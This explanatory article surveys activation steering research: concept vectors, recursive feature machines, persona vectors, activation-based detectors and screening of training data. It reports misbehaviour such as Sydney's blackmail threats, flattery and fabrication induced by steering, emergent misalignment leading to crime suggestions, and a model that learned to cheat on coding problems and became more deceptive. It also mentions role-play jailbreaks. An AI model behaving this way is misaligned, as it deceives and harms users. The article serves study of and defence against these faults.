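# Steering personas, moods and expertise inside language models: can it produce specialised and safe systems?

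## How a persona, mood or field of expertise can be a direction inside a model

Steering changes how a large language model behaves by altering its internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers have found that a character the model can play, an emotional tone or a field of expertise often corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the numbers the model computes. Strengthening or weakening that pattern makes the character, tone or expertise more or less apparent in the model's answers.

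Some of these researchers hope to make specialised models this way. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, a mathematician at MIT who helped to find and steer more than 500 such patterns, said in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* that with a good enough understanding of the patterns, people could build highly specialised models that are still safe to use. But a steered model might sound like a specialist without gaining any expertise. Changing its mood might also change its judgement, or the effect might fade as a conversation goes on. To assess these possibilities, one needs to know what steering alters, and the arithmetic is fairly simple.

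### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a second step transforms each list separately. The layer adds the results to the lists it received. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

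An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model used in early steering experiments, each activation holds 1,600 numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model used in much of the later work, has 32 layers, so it produces 32 activations for every token. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text, unlike weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

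Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 1,600 numbers fix a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space describes how the numbers change relative to one another, with some rising, some falling and some staying the same. Steering depends on the claim that many concepts a person would recognise correspond to such directions. For example, the further an activation lies along the direction for sadness, the more sadness there is in the text the model is reading or about to write. A direction that tracks a concept is called a concept vector.

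The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), traces it to earlier programs that gave each word a single list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". In modern models, very simple classifiers can read grammar, places and dates from the activations. The survey finds much stronger support for a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, than for a strong form in which all of them are. Its main counterexample to the strong form is a model trained on the moves of a board game, whose representation of the board looked non-linear. Neel Nanda later found a linear representation in a model of the same kind,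 so a concept that looks non-linear may prove to be linear when described in the right way.

Models seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and pushing an activation along one also moves it a little along others. Bartoszcze and colleagues therefore warn of side effects.

### Origins

Researchers had edited activations in image generators and language models before 2023, but two papers from that year shaped how people steer models now. In August, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, fed a model the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a new text. After the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult,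 while the steered one wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the broader programme and divided it into reading concepts from activations and controlling them, with examples ranging from honesty and power-seeking to emotion. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, strengthened the activity related to the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude, and the model's answers began to dwell on the bridge, as Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) recount in *Aggregate and conquer*. Anthropic found the bridge pattern in a search that didn't target any particular concept, whereas researchers working on personas and moods usually name the concept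 first and then collect examples of it.

### Persona, mood and expertise

A persona is who the model speaks as. It may be a named person such as Ada Lovelace, a type such as a conspiracy theorist, or the helpful Assistant that a chat model plays by default. Researchers also use the term "persona vector" for a single character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users. A mood is the emotional tone of the model's answers, such as boastful, overjoyed, calm or desperate. A model can have a mood in this sense whether or not it feels anything. Expertise is what the model can do in a field, such as finding a valid proof or reading a scan correctly.

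These come apart easily. A model could answer as Ada Lovelace, in a boastful mood, and get the algebra wrong.

The same method can extract directions for personas, moods and expertise, which is convenient but makes them easy to confuse. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) applied one procedure to 512 concepts in five classes: personas, moods, experts, fears, and people who love a particular place. They asked each steered model five questions and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether the answers fitted the concept. One question for experts was what kind of problem makes them forget to eat or sleep. When asked what question had got it hooked, a model steered towards "number theorist" mentioned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the distribution of prime numbers. Those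 topics fit a number theorist, but mentioning them isn't evidence that the model has become better at number theory. A high score for "experts" on this benchmark means only that the answers suit the role.

### The difference in means

The simplest way to find a concept vector starts from two sets of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. *Persona vectors* (Anthropic, 2025) automates this step with software that takes a trait's name and a short description and writes prompts that draw out opposite behaviours. Davarmanesh and colleagues compare prompts instead of responses. They write 400 prompts, each asking the model for its thoughts on a general statement, and add an instruction to half of them, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage.

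Either way, one averages the activations of each set at a chosen layer and subtracts:

v = m₁ − m₀

Here m₁ is the mean activation with the trait and m₀ the mean without it. Dividing v by its own length gives a vector u of length 1, which keeps the direction and discards the size. To steer, one replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + αu

where α is the steering coefficient. A positive coefficient strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

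Suppose an activation held only two numbers, and its mean was (2, 1) for flattering responses and (0, 1) for plain ones. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (2, 0), which has length 2, so the unit direction is (1, 0). If the model computes the activation (0.5, 3) in a new conversation, adding 1.5 times the unit direction gives (2, 3). This raises the first number to its mean for flattering responses and leaves the second unchanged.

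The same example shows how to measure a trait without changing it. The projection of an activation is how far it extends along the concept vector. If the vector has length 1, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the projection. For (0.5, 3), it is 0.5 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 0.5. The flattering mean projects to 2 and the plain mean to 0, so 0.5 is nearer the plain end. After steering, the projection is 2. A developer can monitor the trait by tracking this number through a conversation. The projection can also trigger a correction, as in activation capping, which steers only when the projection leaves its normal range.

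Averaging is meant to cancel whatever is unrelated to the trait. One response may be about tax and another about cats, but if both sets cover the same questions, the topics drop out of the subtraction. Any difference between the sets remains. If the flattering responses had also been longer, and the second number had tracked length, their mean might have been (2, 2). The direction would then have tilted, and steering towards flattery would also have made the answers longer.

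Anthropic tried monitoring on two small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download, inspect and alter), Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The team wrote system prompts, the instructions placed before a conversation, that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection before each answer began. The projection predicted which persona the answer would show. Prediction establishes only a correlation, as Zou and colleagues point out, and a direction that tracks a concept well may still fail to control it. Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers added the sycophancy vector, the model flattered the user, and when they added the hallucination vector, it made up facts.

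In a real model, the researcher repeats the addition for every token and at many layers, with a separate vector for each layer. Davarmanesh and colleagues steered 31 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients between 0.55 and 1. For Qwen 2.5 32B they used coefficients from 15 to 21, so a coefficient means little without knowing the model. They generally set the bottom of each range at a value large enough to change the answer, and the top at a value that produced incomplete or incoherent text.

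The recipe also doesn't specify which token's activation to average, and the choice has a surprisingly large effect. Each prompt in the benchmark ends with four tokens that mark the start of the model's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Davarmanesh and colleagues computed the difference in means at each of these tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried using, at each layer, the token that drew most heavily on the added instruction. The scores below are the share of answers that fitted the concept. They somewhat overstate the method's performance because they count each question at the coefficient that worked best for it.

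| Token used | Personas | Experts | Moods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 39.0% | 9.2% | 53.9% |
| The word "assistant" | 12.4% | 14.1% | 80.8% |
| Marker that closes the header | 48.9% | 43.1% | 97.1% |
| Line break | 27.4% | 43.7% | 97.8% |
| Chosen layer by layer | 60.2% | 61.0% | 97.8% |

Moods are easy to steer, with scores above 80% at three of the four fixed tokens. Personas and experts are harder, and a researcher who picked the opening marker would have concluded that expert roles hardly steer at all. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. Other methods of computing the vector from the two sets, such as regression and recursive feature machines (the algorithm used in the study of 500 patterns), require the same choice of token.

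### Beside the system prompt and fine-tuning

Developers can already specialise a model by instructing it in a system prompt to act as, for example, a tax adviser, or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text the model reads | The ability to send text |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The weights, or an owner who will run the training |
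| Steering | The activations, while the model runs | The ability to read and alter activations |

Turner and colleagues concede that prompting needs fewer resources than steering and is more flexible. But steering has a coefficient that can be set to any strength between weak and strong, whereas a word can only be included in a prompt or left out. Steering also requires someone to find a coefficient and a layer that work.

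Finding a steering vector by difference in means takes less computation than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has to work backwards through the model to compute how each weight should change, while difference in means only requires running the model forwards, so any machine that can run the model can also produce the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and can be combined with prompts. But fine-tuning is better understood and more flexible, and Turner and colleagues, who helped to invent steering, doubted that it could teach a model a new skill. Their doubt matters to anyone who wants a model with an expert's abilities and not just an expert's manner.

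Access may be the most practical difference. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that changing activations requires white-box access, meaning the ability to see and change the model's internal workings. A customer who uses a model over the internet normally sends and receives text, and commercial interfaces generally did not expose activations when Turner and colleagues wrote. A hospital that wanted a steered medical assistant would have to run an open-weight model on machines it controls, or persuade the developer of a closed model to do the steering.

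## The case for building specialised models from concept vectors

Radhakrishnan and his colleagues Daniel Beaglehole, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin think that language models contain more knowledge than they express in their answers. His hope for specialised models that stay safe starts from this idea. They describe a test in which researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, how many people worked at the BBC. The model replied that it didn't have the exact number, but the researchers could get the information by asking indirectly.

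If much of a model's knowledge is like this, a developer who wants a specialist may not need to teach the model much. The developer would find the vector for the field and strengthen it until the knowledge showed in the answers. The developer could also use vectors for invented facts or toxic language to detect those faults while the specialist worked, and weaken the vectors when the faults appeared. In UC San Diego's *Steering AI*, Belkin listed bias, misinformation and toxic language among the problems of current models and said the technique could make models safer and more reliable.

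The four researchers made the full case in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the specialised models would be safe and "really effective at certain tasks" if researchers understood the representations well enough. The study meets only part of that condition, by offering a quick way to find and strengthen a concept that someone has named in advance and a way to detect it in a model's activity.

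### The recursive feature machine

Radhakrishnan compares an untargeted search, like the one that found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern, to casting a big net for one species of fish and then sorting through the whole catch. His team instead searches for a chosen concept by training a recursive feature machine on labelled prompts. He, Beaglehole and Belkin had described this algorithm in *Science* two years earlier.

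To find the "conspiracy theorist" concept, the team takes 100 prompts that clearly relate to conspiracies, labelled 1, and 100 that don't, labelled 0. They run each prompt through the language model and record one token's activation at every layer. Each layer then has its own set of activations x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and the rest of the procedure runs separately for each layer.

The next step is to train a predictor that guesses the label from the activation. The recursive feature machine uses a kernel predictor, which scores a new activation by how closely it resembles the labelled ones. The resemblance between two activations x and z is

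K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

The part under the square root is a squared distance. M is a square table of numbers that sets how much a difference in each direction adds to that distance. M starts as the identity matrix, which counts all directions equally and gives the ordinary distance. The exponential converts distance into a similarity score, which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. L sets how quickly the score falls as distance grows.

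The predictor's score for a new activation z is a weighted sum of its resemblances to the training activations:

f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + α₂K(z, x₂) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ)

The weights come from a single calculation, which statisticians call kernel ridge regression:

α = (G + λI)⁻¹ y

Here G is the table of resemblances between every pair of training activations, y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix. Without λ, the weights would reproduce the training labels exactly. A small positive λ makes the fit less exact, so the predictor relies less on quirks of individual prompts. Like computing a difference in means, this step needs only activations from running the model forwards.

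A trained predictor can tell the researchers whether a concept is present, but they still need a direction to steer along. They get it by checking which changes to an activation would alter the predictor's score:

M = (1/n) × [∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ]

The gradient ∇f(x₁) has one entry for each number in the activation, giving the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a square table called the outer product. Averaging these tables over all the training activations gives the average gradient outer product. The more strongly a direction affects the score, the larger its value in this averaged table, with values near zero for directions that have no effect.

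Suppose each activation had two numbers, and the gradient was (0.8, 0.1) at one training activation and (0.6, −0.1) at another. The average table would have rows (0.50, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01). Its top eigenvector, the direction in which a small step has the largest average squared effect on the score, is about (1.00, 0.02). This points almost exactly along the first number because the predictor depends almost entirely on that number.

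The algorithm is called "recursive" because it then puts the new M back into the kernel and trains the predictor again. In the example, a difference of 1 in the first number now adds 0.50 to the squared distance between two activations, while the same difference in the second number adds only 0.01. The second predictor can therefore ignore most of what was irrelevant to the first. After a few rounds, the top eigenvector of M becomes the layer's concept vector. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the one that agrees with the labels. They then steer the model by adding a multiple of each layer's vector to that layer's activations, as with a difference in means.

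A linear predictor assumes that the score changes at the same rate everywhere. A kernel predictor is curved, so the score can change steeply in one region and level off in another, and averaging these rates of change across the data still shows which directions mattered. The table's further eigenvectors help when a concept spreads over several directions. But if the prompts are badly chosen, a kernel predictor can pick up an irrelevant difference between them, such as length, just as a difference in means can.

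### Five hundred and twelve concepts

The *Science* study applied this procedure to the 512 concepts that Davarmanesh and colleagues later reused, roughly 100 in each of the five classes. The classes were fears (from marriage to buttons), experts (including a medievalist and a social influencer), moods (including "detachedly amused"), places (including Boston and Kuala Lumpur) and personas (including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson). Earlier work had mostly steered a few broad traits such as honesty or harmfulness, but a developer who wants a specialist in medieval history needs vectors for much narrower concepts.

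UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the team worked with some of the largest models with public weights, including Llama and DeepSeek. Extracting a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and fewer than 500 training samples. At that rate, one chip could process all 512 concepts in under nine hours. In the 2025 version of the work, Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts for some concepts.

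In one demonstration, the researchers strengthened the "conspiracy theorist" concept in a model that handles images and text, then asked it about the "Blue Marble", the Apollo 17 crew's photograph of Earth. The model answered that the Earth is flat and that NASA had produced the image to hide this. The concept evidently shaped the content of the answer as well as its tone, since the model could presumably have described the photograph correctly otherwise. The researchers also used the method to make a model less likely to refuse requests and to improve its translation of Python code into C++.

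The method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English, which is useful to anyone who wants to offer one specialised model in several countries. The result is also modest evidence that the vectors do more than make certain English words more likely, since a vector that did only that would be of little use for steering an answer in Hindi.

A safe specialist would probably need several concepts at once, such as a field of expertise, a patient manner and a strong aversion to guessing. The simplest way to combine concepts is to add their vectors at each layer:

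c = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂

The numbers a₁ and a₂ set how much of each concept to include. According to Beaglehole and colleagues, earlier attempts to steer with such sums had failed, and they believed their method was the first to make them work in open-ended writing. For instance, they combined dishonesty with Shakespearean English and got untruthful answers in Shakespearean style. They also steered concepts that come in degrees, such as the rating in a product review, by training the predictor on graded labels instead of yes-or-no labels. Such examples show that two concepts can appear together in an answer, but a developer would also want to know how often they do, and whether adding a third or fourth vector weakens the first two.

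### Detecting concepts as well as adding them

Concept vectors can also be used to monitor a model for a concept. Beaglehole and colleagues project the activations at each layer onto one or more concept vectors, then train a predictor on the combined projections from all layers. Combining layers can detect a concept that is only partly detectable in any one of them.

They tested these detectors on seven benchmarks for made-up facts, toxic language, harmful requests and untruthful text. For made-up facts, they compared detectors that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B itself, both of which they asked to judge the text.

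| Test | Best detector using activations | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3.1 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (correct or invented answers to questions) | 93.8% | 65.2% | 60.0% |
| FAVA (text that may contain an invented fact) | 68.4% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| HaluEval-Wild (sorting user queries that tend to cause invention into six types) | 70.2% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

On HaluEval, the detector was right far more often than the small model's direct answers. This fits the claim that a model's activations hold information that doesn't reach its answers. But it isn't a clean test, because the detector learned from thousands of labelled examples and the judges worked from a prompt. The detector's lead over GPT-4o on FAVA is also smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. On TruthGen, a benchmark for truthfulness, a detector built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model beat GPT-4o,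 but one built on the 8-billion-parameter model did not.

The recursive feature machine accounts for only part of this performance. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 93.5% on HaluEval when it also combined information from all the layers. The recursive feature machine had a larger advantage in a harder test, where the researchers learned the directions from question answering and applied them to a more general set of texts. Using only the best layer, it scored 82.0%, against 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. This result may be more relevant to real products, where a monitor would often process text unlike its training examples.

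A monitor of this kind adds little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. It could run continuously alongside a specialised model and alert a person when, for example, a medical answer looked invented. At 93.8% accuracy, it would still misjudge about one HaluEval answer in 16, so it would be more useful for flagging answers to check than for guaranteeing that they are correct.

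### A better way to read the vector

The 512-concept benchmark also exposed a weakness in the original method. Beaglehole and colleagues took their training activations from a fixed position near the end of each prompt, at the marker that closes the header of the model's turn. When Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan ran the recursive feature machine that way on Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 49.3% across the benchmark and only 10.3% on fears.

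The researchers suspected that the concepts were present but that the original method had read them from the wrong place. They couldn't try every combination, because with four candidate tokens and 32 layers there are 4³², or about 18 billion billion, ways to choose one token per layer. They chose tokens using the model's attention weights instead, which add up to 1 for each token and set how much information it takes from earlier ones. Half of the training prompts contained an instruction, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage. A token that gives much of its attention to that instruction is probably carrying information about the fear. At each layer, the researchers added up each candidate's attention to the instruction in each prompt, took its highest total across the prompts, and chose the candidate whose highest total was largest.

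This change raised the overall score to 78.2%. For example, when the researchers steered the model towards a behavioural economist using the line break as their fixed token, it introduced itself as a cognitive psychologist, which is close but wrong. With the token chosen by attention, it talked about the paradox of choice and analysis paralysis.

Davarmanesh and colleagues next changed the labels. The original method gives every prompt that contains the instruction the label 1, as if the instruction always had the same effect. But an instruction to act as someone afraid of snakes will change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" So they replaced the 1 with the share of attention that the chosen token gives to the instruction. If that share is 0.4 for one prompt and 0.05 for another, the predictor learns that the concept is much more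 active in the first. Prompts without the instruction keep the label 0.

| Class | Fixed token, yes-or-no labels | Token chosen by attention, yes-or-no labels | Token chosen by attention, graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Places | 20.0% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

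The averages hide large differences between the classes. Most of the rise from 49.3% to 78.2% comes from fears and places, the classes least useful for building a specialist. Choosing a better token did almost nothing for personas, but graded labels raised their score by about 31 points. Experts gained from both changes, while moods had no room to improve.

With yes-or-no labels, the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Choosing tokens by attention improved both the simple difference in means and the recursive feature machine by roughly 30 points. The difference in means then scored 74.4%, only about four points below the recursive feature machine. The recursive feature machine has a clearer advantage with graded labels, which the study's version of difference in means cannot use. Linear regression can use them, and they raised its score from 50.8% to 83.5%, still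 11 points below the recursive feature machine.

The researchers also used attention to decide which layers to steer. For each layer, they tested whether the chosen token attended to the instruction more than expected by chance. They shuffled the token's attention weights among the earlier tokens 500 times and counted how often the instruction received as much attention as it had before shuffling. In a trial with 25 concepts, steering the layers that did best on this test worked much better than steering those that did worst. For Llama 3.1 8B, steering every available layer worked best. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, steering about 70 worked best, though steering half of them worked nearly as well.

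### What counted as success

Davarmanesh and colleagues say their full method successfully steers about 95% of the concepts, but the exact figure, 94.8%, is best understood as the share of questions that the method could get the model to answer in character. According to their appendix, GPT-4o marks each of a concept's five answers 1 or 0. The concept's score is the average of those marks, and a class's score is the average over its concepts. No concept has to reach a pass mark, so a score of 80% could mean that every concept had four fitting answers out of five, or that four-fifths of the concepts had five and the rest had none.

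"Could" matters here because each question is scored at the coefficient that worked best for it, so trying more coefficients gives more chances to succeed. On Llama 3.1 8B, they tried ten coefficients with graded labels but only six with yes-or-no labels in the main comparison, so they repeated the yes-or-no version with all ten. It still averaged only about 78%, so the extra attempts don't explain the improvement. In the repeat, the score for places fell from 78% to 73%. The ten coefficients included the original six, so the best of ten should never have scored worse than the best of six. The most likely explanation is that either the model's answers or GPT-4o's marks varied between runs, in which case differences of a few points in these tables mean little.

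A deployed specialist would have to use a coefficient set before the question arrived. Its success rate would presumably be lower than the benchmark's, but the benchmark doesn't show how much lower. The sample questions also set a 20-word limit for answers, which is enough to reveal a fear of mushrooms but much too short for a legal opinion. Even some of the showcased answers were judged generously. When the model was steered towards a fear of bacteria, its answer for the scariest thing in the world was tapeworms, which are animals.

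### Whether steering is brittle

Critics call steering brittle, meaning that small choices by the researcher can make it work or fail. Davarmanesh and colleagues say the same of earlier methods, but their results partly answer the criticism. They steered hundreds of concepts that had looked impossible to steer, so many earlier failures came from how the concept vectors were extracted, not from the model. They also replaced a choice that researchers had made by hand with a rule that a computer can apply to any concept.

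But the method is clearly brittle, since its score on fears rises from 10% to 73% when researchers read a different token. The new rule for choosing the token is also sensitive to how attention is summarised across prompts. The researchers picked each token by its highest attention to the instruction on any prompt. When they used its average attention over all the prompts, which sounds just as reasonable, the score for places dropped from 77.9% to 52.7%, while the score for personas rose from 62.7% to 68.3%. Nothing in the reasoning behind the rule would have led them to expect this. A developer can't assume that a rule that worked for one kind of concept will work for another, so each new specialist would need its own tests, which might take longer than the minute needed for extraction.

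### Newer and larger models

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin also observed that newer and larger models were more steerable. If this holds generally, control would improve along with ability, which would strengthen their case a good deal and make the 49.3% result on a small model less worrying. The later results from Davarmanesh and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this pattern.

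| Model | Yes-or-no labels | Graded labels | Graded labels, three times as many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 94.8% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 85.9% |

With graded labels, the smallest model scores highest. Llama 3.3 70B is newer than Llama 3.1 70B and the same size, but it does worse with yes-or-no labels and better with graded ones. Graded labels made steering worse in Llama 3.1 70B until the researchers raised the number of training prompts from 400 to 1,200. Each model also had its own range of coefficients, which makes close comparisons unreliable. The original observation may still be right for the original method, but the ranking of the models seems to depend heavily on the method used to extract the vectors.

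*Do no harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a contrary result from another technique. Llama 3.3 resisted steering significantly more than Llama 3.1, particularly on moral questions. The experimenters used tools from Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models, to adjust the ten features most relevant to a concept such as fairness or empathy, and then gave the models ethical dilemmas. Moral judgements may be harder to steer than a preference such as a fondness for Boston. That might be welcome in a safe specialist, since a developer would want steering to change the model's expertise but not its moral judgement.

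The *Science* team couldn't test closed models such as Claude, according to UC San Diego, but they expect the method to work on any open model, perhaps even those small enough to run on a laptop. The method currently adds the same vectors whatever the user asks, so a model steered towards medieval history would be steered that way even when asked about a headache. The team next plans to make the steering adapt to the input and application.

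## The case for using concept vectors to shape and guard a trained character

Concept vectors can also help developers who don't want to steer the finished model. Companies train their chat models to have a particular character, usually a helpful and honest one, and some researchers would rather preserve that character than steer the model into a specialist persona. They use the vectors to measure whether further training has changed the character, and to correct the training if it has. A hospital could fine-tune a model on medical examples as usual, then use the vectors to check whether it had also started flattering patients or inventing facts.

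Public failures explain much of the interest in using concept vectors to shape a model's character. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney, which declared love for users and threatened them with blackmail. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes identified as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments, and ChatGPT's sycophancy became a standard example of an unwanted trait, cited in The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*. Anthropic opens its account of persona vectors with Sydney and MechaHitler, and admits that shaping a model's character is still "more of an art than a science". However, its experiments used the small Qwen and Llama models on which the team had also tested monitoring, not those chatbots.

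### From a description to a measurement

To compute a persona vector, researchers need answers in which the model shows the trait and answers in which it shows the opposite. To get these for "evil", Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, have the model answer the same questions under a system prompt that tells it to be evil and under one that tells it to be helpful. Another language model judges the answers, and the researchers keep only the questions on which both instructions worked. This filter matters because a model trained to be harmless may ignore the instruction to be evil, and its polite answers would blur the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers.

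Anthropic concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. In principle, the software can handle any trait someone can describe. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits and found that some behaviours, including evil, appear as ordinary persona directions in one model but act more like safety rules in another, where the standard procedure can't recover them. The traits a developer most wants to watch may therefore be the hardest to extract from a well-guarded model.

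The projection can predict an answer's persona in advance. Anthropic's team says it doesn't know the mechanism, but suspects the prediction works because a persona lasts for many tokens, so a model that has just shown a trait will probably show it again.

The same measurement can show how training has changed a model. Fine-tuning on one of Anthropic's datasets, a set of maths questions with wrong answers, made models more inclined to be evil, to flatter and to make things up. Anthropic reports that changes of this kind, whether intended or not, correlated strongly with movement along the matching persona vectors. The result is strange, and the method's value depends partly on why it happens.

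### How bad car advice can change a character

Betley and colleagues had found the effect earlier in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

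After GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes it harder to catch bad training data by reading it.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This separate network breaks each activation into components called features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can steer along it as they would along a persona vector. Unlike a difference in means, this method doesn't require anyone to name the trait in advance.

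The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The researchers measured each feature's average activity on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned behaviour, before and after the bad training. They kept the 1,000 features that looked most promising, steered GPT-4o with each one, and then kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

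Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters a model learns from its pretraining text, some of whom are villains. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the answers in the new dataset more probable. If those answers are bad advice, strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes all 6,000 of them more probable at once. But such a character also gives bad advice on subjects outside the dataset, such as bank robbery.

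Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes persona directions extracted before any bad fine-tuning, which makes it harder to dismiss them as a by-product of that training.

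OpenAI's researchers also found the damage easy to reverse. They took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 training steps, almost no misalignment remained on their main test. They give the number of good examples needed as 120 in one place, 200 in another and "a few hundred" in the abstract. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to normal even after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another field seems to suppress the general misaligned character but leave more of the original tendency to write insecure code.

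A few hundred good examples can repair the model, so persona features may be mainly useful for detecting that a repair is needed. When models were trained on mixtures of good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad examples, while scores on the misalignment tests were still 0%. Those scores first rose above zero when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

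Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early-warning system, but they found this one by looking for a fault they already knew about. When they searched without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic features were still among the 100 whose activity had risen most. Someone would then have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

### Screening data before training

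An early warning is cheaper still if it comes before training. Anthropic does this with a measure called the projection difference. For each question in a dataset, the researchers compare the dataset's answer with the answer the model would have written itself:

d = (1/n) × [(p₁ − q₁) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)]

Here p₁ is the projection of the dataset's first answer onto the persona vector, q₁ is the projection of the model's own answer to the same question, and n is the number of questions.

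Two equally flattering training answers can affect a model differently, depending on how it already answers those questions. Suppose both project to 1.6 along the sycophancy vector, while the model's own answers project to 0.4 and 1.5. The first training answer exceeds the model's own by 1.2, so it would teach the model to flatter much more than it does now. The second exceeds the model's own by only 0.1, so it would teach almost no additional flattery.

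The average projection difference predicted well which of Anthropic's datasets would strengthen which traits. The team then tested the measure on individual examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. They trained separate models on the examples with the highest projection differences, those with the lowest, and a random selection. The models trained on the high group showed more of the trait than those trained on the random selection, and the models trained on the low group usually showed less. The pattern held even after another language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait.

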